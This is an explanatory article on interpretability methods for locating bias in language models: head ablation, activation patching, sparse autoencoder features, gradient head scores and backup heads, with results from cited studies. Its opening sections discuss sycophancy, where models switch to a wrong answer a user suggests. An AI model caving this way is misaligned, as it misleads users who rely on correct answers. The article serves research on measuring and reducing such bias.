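# Locating bias in language models with attention-head ablation and sparse autoencoder features

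## What does it mean to locate a bias in a model's components?

Bias localisation means trying to find which internal parts of a language model cause its biased answers. For example, a model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly, but switch to B, a wrong answer, when a user repeats the question and adds "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) study such switches in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. The added sentence contains no evidence about the question, so the answer should stay the same. Researchers can record every number an open model computes while answering, so they can compare the two runs to look for the parts that cause the switch.

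The comparison needs a bias-susceptible input, which leads the model to give a biased answer or is designed to, and a control input, which is the same except for the element that triggers the biased answer. Here, the question with the added sentence is the bias-susceptible input, and the plain question is the control.

The comparison also requires dividing the model into parts, or components. Work on bias mostly uses attention heads and sparse autoencoder features. Attention heads are part of the model's own design; Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 in each of its 28 layers, or 784 in total. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that researchers train afterwards to split the model's internal activity into many directions, each of which is called a feature.

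### Heads and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers that at first represents only that token. Each layer of the model computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP, which is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the logits of the option letters.

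Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. We write x_j for the stream at position j. Each attention head moves information between positions in three steps.

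First, the head computes how much weight A_ij position i should give to each position j up to and including itself. It multiplies x_i by a query matrix and x_j by a key matrix, takes the dot product of the two results, and passes the products through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights summing to one. Second, it multiplies each x_j by a value matrix and averages the results with those weights:

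r_i = Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

Third, it multiplies r_i by an output matrix W_O and adds the product to the stream at position i.

The query and key matrices determine where a head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable. In the opening example, a head at the last token of the prompt might put most of its attention weight on the letter B in the user's sentence and add a vector that raises the logit of B. Another head could have the same attention pattern but add a vector that has no effect on the answer.

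A layer has many heads, and the standard description stacks their results into one long vector before multiplying by one large output matrix. This hides a useful fact. Cut the large matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product becomes a sum:

W_O [r^1; r^2; …] = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + …

Each head contributes its own term, so a researcher can remove one term without changing the others in that layer. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) removes heads this way in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The output matrix in those models has no constant term, so setting a head's slice of the stacked vector to zero subtracts only that head's contribution. Researchers also replace the slice with the head's average output or its output on another input.

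Subtracting a head's output is exact only at the point where the head adds it. Every later layer then receives a different vector, and later layers do not respond in proportion to the change because they contain softmaxes, MLPs with thresholds, and a normalisation step that rescales the whole vector (Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their algebra for simplicity). Two heads that each move the logit of B slightly may move it a great deal together, or hardly at all. A head's share of a biased answer therefore depends on what the rest of the model is doing, even though its output is well defined.

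### Features of a sparse autoencoder

An attention head is a large unit whose output can have thousands of entries, and it may serve more than one purpose. Single neurons, the individual entries inside an MLP, are smaller units but are worse in this respect. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

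Superposition may be part of the explanation. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but text has far more than 512 properties worth tracking. Because most properties are absent from most tokens, a network can represent each property with its own direction and let the directions overlap slightly, with some interference on the rare occasions when properties with overlapping directions occur together. Each neuron therefore contributes to many directions.

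Bricken and colleagues also trained models so sparse that superposition could not occur, and the neurons still mixed meanings, so superposition is not the only cause. They explain this with a toy model that has a single on/off neuron and meets four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the right token with certainty in A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes A and B.

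A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It takes an activation vector x from the model (from an MLP, say, or from the residual stream), turns it into a longer vector f, and rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The constants b_enc and b_dec go by the name of "biases" in engineering, which has nothing to do with biased answers. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, and each such direction is one feature. The matching entry of f is the feature's activation value on the current token. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a large collection of activation vectors:

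loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sum penalizes every unit of activation, so most entries of f end up at zero, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Training also keeps every direction at length one. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that without this constraint, training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations, with no gain in sparsity.

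These dictionaries are large. For their 512-neuron layer, Bricken and colleagues trained versions with 512 to 131,072 features on about 8 billion activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives 16 to 128 times the width of the residual stream as typical. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose stream has 4,096 entries, that is 65,536 to 524,288 features for one layer.

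Because the rebuilt vector is a sum over features, a researcher can subtract a single feature's direction times its activation from x, much as one subtracts a head. Unlike heads, which are part of the model itself, features come from a second training run on a particular sample of text, and the reconstruction always leaves some error. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

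The word "feature" can also mislead. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, use it for a property of the input that humans can understand and that the model encodes. An SAE feature is an entry in a dictionary, and someone has to check whether it matches such a property.

### Which bias?

In this literature, "bias" covers at least three kinds of behaviour, which differ in how researchers can tell that an answer is biased.

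A model shows social bias when its answers favour or stereotype a social group. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) ask models whether men or women are more trustworthy, and count the answer "men" as unfair. The question has no answer key, so the researcher must decide what counts as fair. Alam, who reproduces this set-up, labels a response unfair if it commits to either group and fair if it declines or hedges. Under that rule, picking women is as unfair as picking men, and being fair is close to refusing to answer.

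Cue-induced bias is a model's shift towards an answer because the prompt hints at it without giving evidence. The opening example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user has said. Other cues, such as a fake earlier answer that the prompt attributes to the model, don't involve the user's opinion. The questions here have an answer key, so researchers can measure the bias without judging whether a reply sounds prejudiced. Gupta and colleagues define a flip as a question that the model answers correctly without the cue but answers with the cued wrong option when the cue is present. Their "caving" rate is the share of flips among the questions that the model gets right without the cue.

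The third family's names come from the psychology of human judgment. Anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, happens when an arbitrary number shifts a later estimate towards it. Framing happens when a choice changes because the same outcomes are presented as losses instead of gains. *CogBias* (2026) profiles four families of cognitive bias in language models and tests whether linear directions in the models' activations separate them.

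Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, study only anchoring. They put an irrelevant sentence that mentions a slot machine and a number before a factual question with nine numerical options. In one item, the true answer is 27 days, the low anchor is 15 and the high anchor is 49.

Anchoring closely resembles cue-induced bias because something irrelevant in the prompt moves the answer, and the right answer is known. But nobody in the slot-machine prompt proposes 49 as the answer. Experiments are needed to show whether the same components matter in both cases. Calling both "bias" is no evidence that they do, let alone that either is linked to a stereotype about nurses.

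### Three ways of pairing inputs

Comparing a pair of inputs can only identify components that respond to the difference between them, so how researchers construct the pair matters as much as how they divide the model into components.

The most tightly controlled design is the minimal pair, two texts that differ in one word. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, gave the small version of GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question" followed by either "She" or "He". The model continued the first text as if "She" were the nurse and the second as if "He" were the doctor. Neither text is neutral, so each serves as the control for the other, and the bias is the difference between the model's responses to them. The main advantage of this design is that when the swapped words have the same number of tokens, every position in one run has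 an exact counterpart in the other, so a researcher can move a head's output between runs without ambiguity. However, the result covers only one word in one sentence frame, and a stereotype that appears only over a paragraph of free writing will not be detected.

A second design compares the same question with and without a cue. Gupta and colleagues take multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, logic and common sense from an existing benchmark and present each one both plain and with a cue that points to a wrong option. The plain version serves as a full control. The analysis includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, so ignorance cannot explain a switch when the cue is added.

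The cue makes the prompt longer, however, so token positions no longer line up. Gupta and colleagues therefore intervene only at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. Owusu and colleagues keep the slot-machine sentence in the control but replace its number with a string of X's that takes up the same number of tokens. The control then differs from the anchored prompt only in the number, so the effects of components that merely respond to an odd sentence about slot machines should cancel out.

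The loosest design comes closest to ordinary use, because the model answers in its own words and the answers are sorted afterwards. Han and colleagues ask each question twice, once with the instruction "Please give the answer directly without any reasoning process" and once with "Let's think step by step". An automatic judge labels every answer fair or unfair, and the researchers compare how strongly each head contributes in the fair and unfair answers. Across eight models, the average unfairness score was 51.80 for direct answers and 9.42 for step-by-step ones.

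It also gives up most of the matching between fair and unfair examples, because the model's output, rather than the example's design, determines which group an example goes in. Every question appears with both a direct and a step-by-step answer, so Han and colleagues argue that the groups match in content. But the groups match much less closely if direct answers fill most of one and step-by-step answers most of the other. They can then differ in length, wording and style as well as in fairness, and a head that responds to any of these will stand out.

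### What "located" can mean

Early work shows the gap between observing a model's components and testing their effects. Vig's tool drew attention weights as lines between words, and in sentences about a doctor and a nurse it showed a head linking "She" strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor". Vig took this as a sign that the model may encode gender bias, but left altering the attention to future work. In the same year, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, by Voita and colleagues, reported that a few specialised heads contributed most to the model's performance and that most of the others could be removed without measurably reducing it. This suggested that single heads were worth studying, but it also means that finding no change after removing an arbitrary head proves little. Sparse autoencoders for language models followed in 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues trained them on two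 small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and Bricken and colleagues trained them on a one-layer transformer.

When a paper now says that it has located a bias, it may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that one can read the bias from the component, because the component's activity differs between bias-susceptible and control inputs. Examples are Vig's head and the heads that Gupta and colleagues call readers, whose strongest attention from the answer position most often falls on the letter of the cued option. Gupta and colleagues rightly draw no causal conclusions from this. The cued letter also appears in the list of options, so a head may attend to it only because the model is about to choose it. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that high activation shows presence but not causal necessity, since a later layer may cancel what the component adds.

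A clear description of an SAE feature may also owe more to the text than to anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a transformer with randomised weights. Although human scoring favoured the real model's features, an automatic rater gave the randomised model's features a *higher* median score for interpretability. Many of those features fired on just one token, which makes a description easy to write and confirm.

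A stronger claim is that removing the component removes the bias. To test it, a researcher runs the bias-susceptible input, replaces the component's output, and measures

ΔF = F(output replaced) − F(output untouched)

where F is some number that tracks the bias, such as the logit of B minus the logit of the correct option. If the replacement comes from the control run, the procedure is activation patching. Gupta and colleagues reset heads to their output on the uncued prompt in this way, and in three of the five models they tested, eight heads were enough to undo most of the flips. This is real causal evidence, with one standing caveat: a biased answer can also disappear because the intervention has damaged the model's ability to answer at all.

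The last claim is that altering the component alone produces the bias. The test is to run the model on the control input but replace the component's output with its output from the bias-susceptible run. Cunningham and colleagues ran an equivalent test on features, using a task unrelated to bias. The model reads a text that mentions Alice and Bob, then completes a sentence such as "Alice gave a snack to". The researchers also ran a second version with "Vanessa" in place of Bob and copied the activations of a limited set of features from that run into the original one. The model's predictions moved towards those for the second version.

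The closest Gupta and colleagues come to locating cue-induced bias is an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the average difference, at one layer, between the activations of a version fine-tuned as an assistant and those of the base model, then added this one direction to the base model's activations. On 120 test prompts with cues, the altered base model gave the cued wrong answer 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned version. Adding a random direction did not raise the base model's rate.

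That is impressive for one vector, but it falls short of the full claim. The cue was still in the prompt, so the direction made the model follow a hint rather than produce the wrong answer on its own. The direction also belongs to the whole residual stream, so the experiment does not identify which head matters. The altered model was worse at answering the questions, getting 40% of uncued prompts right compared with 79% for the unaltered model. In addition, 45 of the 120 prompts shared their question with one used to compute the direction.

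Testing whether removing a head eliminates a biased answer is different from testing whether that head alone can produce it. Suppose that without a cue the correct option leads option B by 3 points, and that with the cue two heads each add 2 points to B. B now wins by 1. Removing either head restores the correct answer, but neither head alone could have made B win. Now suppose the model was less confident to begin with, and the correct option led by only 1 point. Either head alone is then enough to make B win, so removing just one doesn't change the answer. The heads do the same thing in both cases, so whether a test locates the bias "in" a given head also depends on how confident the model was without the cue.

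One way to avoid this problem is to measure the shift itself instead of counting flips. Gupta and colleagues report both caving and how far the cue raises the probability of the wrong option. Owusu and colleagues use the difference between the logits of the correct option and the anchor. In the made-up example, a measure in logits credits each head with its 2 points whichever answer the model gives. In a real model, where later layers do not simply add, this measure would be only an approximation, but it would be far less erratic than counting flips.

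Owusu and colleagues also question whether components are the right unit for locating a bias. They kept a chosen part of the model at its values from the control run, replaced everything else with values from the anchored run, and measured how much of the original preference for the correct answer survived. They did this for single components and for connections between components, starting with very small selections and working up. On a summary scale where 1 means that even tiny selections recover the full preference, the best method for connections scored between 0.915 and 0.971 across four models and two kinds of anchor. The corresponding method for components scored between 0.602 and 0.714. They conclude that anchoring is better understood through pathways than through isolated "biased" components. They acknowledge that some of the gap arises because connections allow a more precise selection.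 But a head may pass the anchor to one later component and harmless information to another, and removing the head removes both.

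## How is one attention head's part in a biased answer measured?

To measure one head's part in a biased answer, researchers usually replace the head's output, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the answer changes. The methods differ mainly in what they replace the output with and how they score the answer. One method that needs less computation uses a gradient to estimate the effect of a replacement without making it.

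### Patching from the control input

In an invented example, a model answers a question with two options, one of them biased. It gives the biased option a probability of 0.30 on the control input and 0.70 on the cued input. A researcher stores every head's output from the control run, then runs the cued input again, replacing one head's output with the stored one. The model recomputes everything after that head, and the probability of the biased option falls to 0.45.

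To score the head, it helps to convert probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). When there are only two options, this is the logit of the biased option minus the logit of the other one. The log-odds are +0.85 on the cued input, −0.85 on the control and −0.20 after the patch. The recovery is the share of the cue's effect that the patch undoes:

recovery = (F_cued − F_patched) / (F_cued − F_control) = (0.85 + 0.20) / (0.85 + 0.85) ≈ 62%

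A recovery of 0% means the patch changes nothing, and 100% means it returns the answer fully to the control. A head that works against the cue has a negative recovery. The library *reward-lens* (2026), written for models that rate answers instead of producing them, also divides by the original difference, so 1.0 means the patch has completely removed the preference.

Here, plain probabilities would give almost the same result (0.25 / 0.40, or 62.5%), because all three probabilities lie in the middle of the range. Suppose instead that the cue raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.99 and the patch lowers it to 0.90. The recovery is 57% in log-odds but only 23% in probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends at least one measure that is roughly linear in logits, because most patching effects add up on that scale, while probability exaggerates effects near a threshold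 and flattens them elsewhere. Rai and colleagues add that measuring probability can miss heads that push against the correct answer.

The ratio is unreliable when its denominator is small. If the cue moves the log-odds by only 0.1, a patch that shifts them back by 0.1 for any reason scores 100%. Reporting the raw shift next to the percentage lets readers spot such cases.

Patching in the reverse direction, from the cued run into the control run, tests whether the head can produce the bias by itself. Researchers call the two directions "denoising" and "noising", depending on which run counts as clean. Those names are confusing in bias research, because one person may treat the unbiased run as clean while another treats the biased run as the behaviour to explain. It is safer to state which run the head's output came from and which run it was patched into.

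A head that favours the biased option equally strongly on both inputs will score zero, however much it contributes to the answer.

### The choice of replacement

A researcher without a matched control has to replace the head's output with something else. Zero is the simplest choice, and *reward-lens* suggests it for this situation. Zero ablation shows what the model would do if the head added nothing, but the head's output may never be zero in normal use. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

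Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to study how GPT-2 small finishes sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because one name appears twice in every test sentence. Averaging over the test sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs to answer correctly.

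The reference set needs the same care when measuring bias. Suppose every prompt in it contains a user's suggestion, and the suggestions are split equally among A, B, C and D. A head's average output then no longer indicates which letter was suggested, but it may still indicate that the user made a suggestion. A head that signals the presence of a suggestion would look unimportant, because replacing its output with the average would leave that signal in place.

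Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its actual output on another input from a chosen set, and repeats this for several draws. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean and resample ablation because both keep the model closer to its usual activations than zeros or random noise do. The two can give different results because, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains, mean ablation averages the activations, whereas resample ablation averages the effects. For example, a head might output +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, followed by a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Mean ablation feeds that unit 0, so it outputs 0. Resample ablation feeds it +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so its output averages 0.5.

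A small one-person experiment from 2026 shows how much the replacement can matter. Its author trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature became active when a word or phrase occurred for the second time, and the author wanted to know which head in the layer drove it. Over 2,000 test sequences, zero-ablating head L12H3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. The author had begun writing up the zero-ablation result as evidence of a circuit made of one head and one feature.

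The author's explanation is that no head outputs exactly zero during training, so the model reacts unpredictably when one does. That is plausible, but the mean-ablation result may also be flawed. The author averaged the head's output over the test sequences, which all contained a repetition, so the average may have kept part of what the head normally writes in response to one. Resample ablation using outputs from sequences without any repetition would be a useful third comparison, but the author didn't run it. This is one person's small study of one layer in one model, and it concerns repeated words, not bias. It is a good reason to try a second replacement before believing a result, but it doesn't establish how often zero ablation and mean ablation disagree.

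Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to compare replacements. Let a component have activation a on one input and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and difference Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with some value v then amounts to a dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The untouched run has λ = 1, and patching in the partner's value gives λ = −1. At λ = 0, the component no longer distinguishes the two inputs. If the activation is 5 with a cue and 3 without, zero ablation has a dose of −4 and moves the component 2.5 times as far as patching does. If the activations were 1 and −1, zero would be the midpoint, and ablation would move the component half as far as patching. Zeroing a list of components therefore gives each one a different dose, none of which the researcher chose. Ahmad and colleagues developed the scale for single neurons and similar directions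 on a true/false task, but the same arithmetic applies to a head's output along any one direction.

### Scoring every head

So far the answer has been a single probability on a single input, but researchers studying social bias often care about an average over many questions, such as the share of answers that a judge labels unfair. In leave-one-out ablation, they switch off one head, run all the questions, record the change in that share, then restore the head and repeat with the next. If 40% of answers are labeled unfair with every head on and 34% with head h off, then h scores 6 percentage points.

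This score is easy to understand, but changes in opposite directions cancel out. If removing a head makes 30 unfair answers fair and 30 fair answers unfair, the head scores zero. With hundreds of heads to choose from, the largest drop is probably partly due to luck, so it needs to be measured again on fresh questions.

Testing heads one at a time also takes a lot of compute. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that it requires a separate evaluation for every head in every layer. This is one reason to look for shortcuts, such as the score that Han and colleagues compute from each head's contributions to fair and unfair answers.

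Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, multiply each head's output by a head mask, m_h, which equals 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is off. They then use a gradient to calculate how a measure of bias would change if m_h moved slightly away from 1.

Their measure is the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). It looks at the vectors in the model's last layer and checks whether stereotyped words lie closer to female words or to male words. For a word w, with female words A and male words B,

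s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the means run over all a in A and all b in B. Let X be words stereotyped as female, such as "emotional", and Y words stereotyped as male. Then

SEAT = | mean of s over X − mean of s over Y | / standard deviation of s over X and Y

and the bias score of head h is

b_h = ∂SEAT / ∂m_h

A positive score means that turning the head down slightly would lower SEAT. Yang and colleagues call such heads biased. Because SEAT is an absolute value, the score doesn't distinguish a head that strengthens stereotypes about women from one that strengthens stereotypes about men.

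The derivative is quick to compute because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives it for every head at once. But it describes only the effect of a tiny change in m_h. Using it to predict the effect of turning the head off assumes that SEAT changes at the same rate all the way from m_h = 1 to m_h = 0. Setting m_h to 0 is also zero ablation, so the prediction shares that method's problems.

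The following costs are for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 784 heads. They include the runs needed for comparison.

| Method | Question it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | What if the head added nothing? | 785 runs per input |
| Mean ablation | What if the head gave only its average output? | 785 runs per input, plus one pass over the reference set |
| Resample ablation, 10 draws | What if the head were responding to some other input? | About 7,850 runs per input |
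| Activation patching | How much of the difference between two inputs depends on the head? | 786 runs per pair |
| Leave-one-out ablation, 500 questions | How far does the head move an average bias score? | 392,500 answers |
| Head-mask gradient | Which way does the bias measure move if the head is turned down slightly? | One forward and one backward pass over the data |

### Testing the gradient scores

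Yang and colleagues computed gender bias scores for the 144 heads of BERT-base, an older model that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting it from left to right. Most heads scored close to zero. 45 scored above zero, a few of them much higher than the rest. They switched off the high-scoring heads to see whether the SEAT score fell. They also switched off the heads with the most negative scores, which should raise the SEAT score, and some randomly chosen heads. To check whether this damaged the model, they measured pseudo-perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting missing words.

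| Heads switched off in BERT-base | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 highest-scored | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 lowest-scored | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| 3 random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

The signs are as predicted. Masking the lowest-scored heads is an especially good check, because a method that just found heads whose removal disrupts the model would get the direction right only by chance. But the effects are small. Removing the top three heads lowers SEAT by about 10%, and also removing the other 42 positive heads lowers it no further and makes the model clearly worse. Yang and colleagues give one figure for random heads at each size, so it is hard to tell whether 1.39 differs meaningfully from 1.36.

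A deeper problem, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is that they chose heads whose removal should lower SEAT and then tested them by measuring SEAT, so the selection method might partly guarantee success. They therefore repeated the test with the log probability bias score, which uses the model's word predictions instead of the geometry of its vectors. For a sentence with a blank, such as "___ is emotional", it compares the probability of "she" in the blank with its probability when "emotional" is blank too. The score is the difference between this result for "she" and the same result for "he".

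The paper presents the results as confirmation, but they are mixed. With the ten highest-scored heads masked, the bias linking women with family and men with careers stayed at 1.39. The bias on mathematics and the arts fell from 1.23 to 0.86, while the bias on science and the arts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 0.99. Masking more heads eventually reduced the science bias, which fell to 0.33 at 40 heads, but masking all 45 raised the career and family bias to 1.57. This second test has no random heads for comparison, and it starts at ten heads, so it omits the set of three that did best on SEAT. It shows that the scores capture something beyond SEAT for some stereotypes, but it hardly shows that the same heads are responsible for gender bias in general.

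### Why attention weights are not enough

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the heads attend more strongly to stereotyped word pairs. They took sentences from a Reddit forum that pair a gendered word with a stereotype, swapped the gendered word, and compared the attention weight between the pair in the two versions. In one example, a high-scoring head had a normalised weight of 0.0167 between "emotional" and "women", and 0.0073 between "emotional" and "men". Over 500 sentences, the heads with positive scores gave significantly more weight to the stereotyped pairing on average, and the other heads did not.

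They compared weights across the swap because a large weight by itself need not indicate bias. A head may connect gendered words to other words for a good reason, such as working out who "she" refers to. Their comparison is fairer than looking at a single weight, but it shows only that the head responds differently to the two sentences, not that its response changes the model's answer.

Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit that attend to the correct name and raise its logit, which they called name movers. They also found two heads that attend to names in the same way but write in the opposite direction and lower the logit, so attention patterns alone would not distinguish them from the name movers. Kadem and Zheng summarise related results from 2019, in which researchers drastically changed attention patterns without changing the model's predictions,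 and found that removing strongly attended words often made little difference.

### Redundant and backup heads

All the methods above can miss a head because of what the other heads are doing. Suppose that a biased answer needs a signal from either of two heads, and that both normally supply it. With head masks m₁ and m₂, a simple formula for this is

bias = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

The bias is 1 when either or both heads are on, and 0 when both are off. Switching off one head at a time therefore gives each a score of zero. The gradient is also zero, because the derivative with respect to the first head's on/off setting, m₁, is 1 − m₂, and m₂ is 1 while the second head is on. Measuring logits instead of counting flips doesn't help, since the logits don't change either. The heads' effect can be detected by removing them in groups, or by putting one head's cued output into the control run, where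 it is enough to produce the bias alone.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once, and the logit difference between the right and wrong names dropped by only 5%. Other heads now supported the right name in their place. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the greatest direct influence after the removal and named them backup name movers. Unlike the two heads in the formula, these heads don't normally support the right name. Wang and colleagues guessed that they take over because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but didn't test this.

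Backup heads are hard to find because they do little until other heads are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. They tested whether this ranking placed the eight known backups in GPT-2 small above the other heads. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ordinary single-head ablation scored 0.60, a standard gradient method scored 0.65 and their method scored 0.94. The score fell to about 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers specifically and not just to any disruption.

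Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, so single-head scores would understate what the group does. However, a researcher must know which main heads to remove before looking for their backups.

Compensation of this kind, which researchers call self-repair, isn't limited to one sentence pattern. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, resample-ablated single heads while several models processed ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect, which is the part of that logit that the head writes itself:

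self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to an answer's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this compensation in many late-layer heads, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit even rose. They concluded that the compensation was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

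Part of the repair comes from plain arithmetic in the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the division shrinks everything else less. If S′ is the new number,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δ(direct effect)

If the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, and the head looks harmful although it was helping. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step may account for about 30% of the repair. In the small model Pythia-160M, they saw zero ablation of a head raise the correct logit in this way, which is another reason to be careful with that method.

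Ahmad and colleagues dispute that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that some later components already push against the main signal in the intact model. When an ablation weakens that signal, the push weakens too, which looks like repair. On their true/false task, they gradually changed the signal in one or two important neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later directions across four models. For 68 of these directions, the contribution varied with the signal's strength, and the relationship was approximately linear over the normal range of activations. Of those 68, 52 opposed the main signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable name-task heads also responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

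This is good evidence that some apparent backups are active all along, and it makes self-repair less mysterious. However, it covers only one word of output on one main task. Ahmad and colleagues also selected directions whose effect on truth-related words was easy to read, so the 52 out of 68 is weak evidence of how common such opposition is in a whole model. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda, because replacing a neuron's value with its value on a matched statement need not shorten the stream the way removing a whole head does.

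The share of a head's effect that the rest of the network hides by compensating for its removal seems to depend on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed enough name-retrieving heads from six Pythia models to take away 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than was lost. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5-logit loss remained. Much of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the favoured name. These heads lowered its logit by 1.1 in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had far less suppression to lift.

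The same score can therefore mean different things in different models. A head that appears to do nothing may still contribute a good deal, especially in a small model. Many of the bias experiments use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, where single-head ablation should hide less of a head's contribution than in GPT-2 small, if biased answers behave like the completion of a name.

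## What has head ablation shown about social stereotypes?

Changing a few attention heads can lower a model's score on a test of social bias. How far the score falls depends heavily on the test. In some experiments, removing random heads also lowered the score, though by less.

### Early work on gendered pronouns

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, were the first to use patching to look for gender bias in GPT-2. They took the idea of a mediator from statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. In their analysis, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a head or neuron is the mediator, like the aspirin.

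Their basic measure compares two possible next words after a prompt such as "The nurse said that":

y = p(he) / p(she)

In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is 3.1 / 22.4, or about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises y to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. They find a head's indirect effect by activation patching, with the probability ratio y as the score. They leave "nurse" in the prompt and replace only the head's output with its output from the "man" prompt.

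Vig and colleagues found that relatively few components accounted for much of the effect, and that some of them strengthened one another. Larger models showed larger effects.

However, "man" is itself gendered, so it is not a neutral control. In a model with no stereotype about nurses, y would be exactly 1 for the original prompt. "The man said that" would still make "he" more likely, and any head that carries a word's gender to the end of the prompt would still have an indirect effect. The experiment therefore finds heads that carry gender, but it doesn't show whether they carry a stereotype about nurses or only the fact that "man" takes the pronoun "he".

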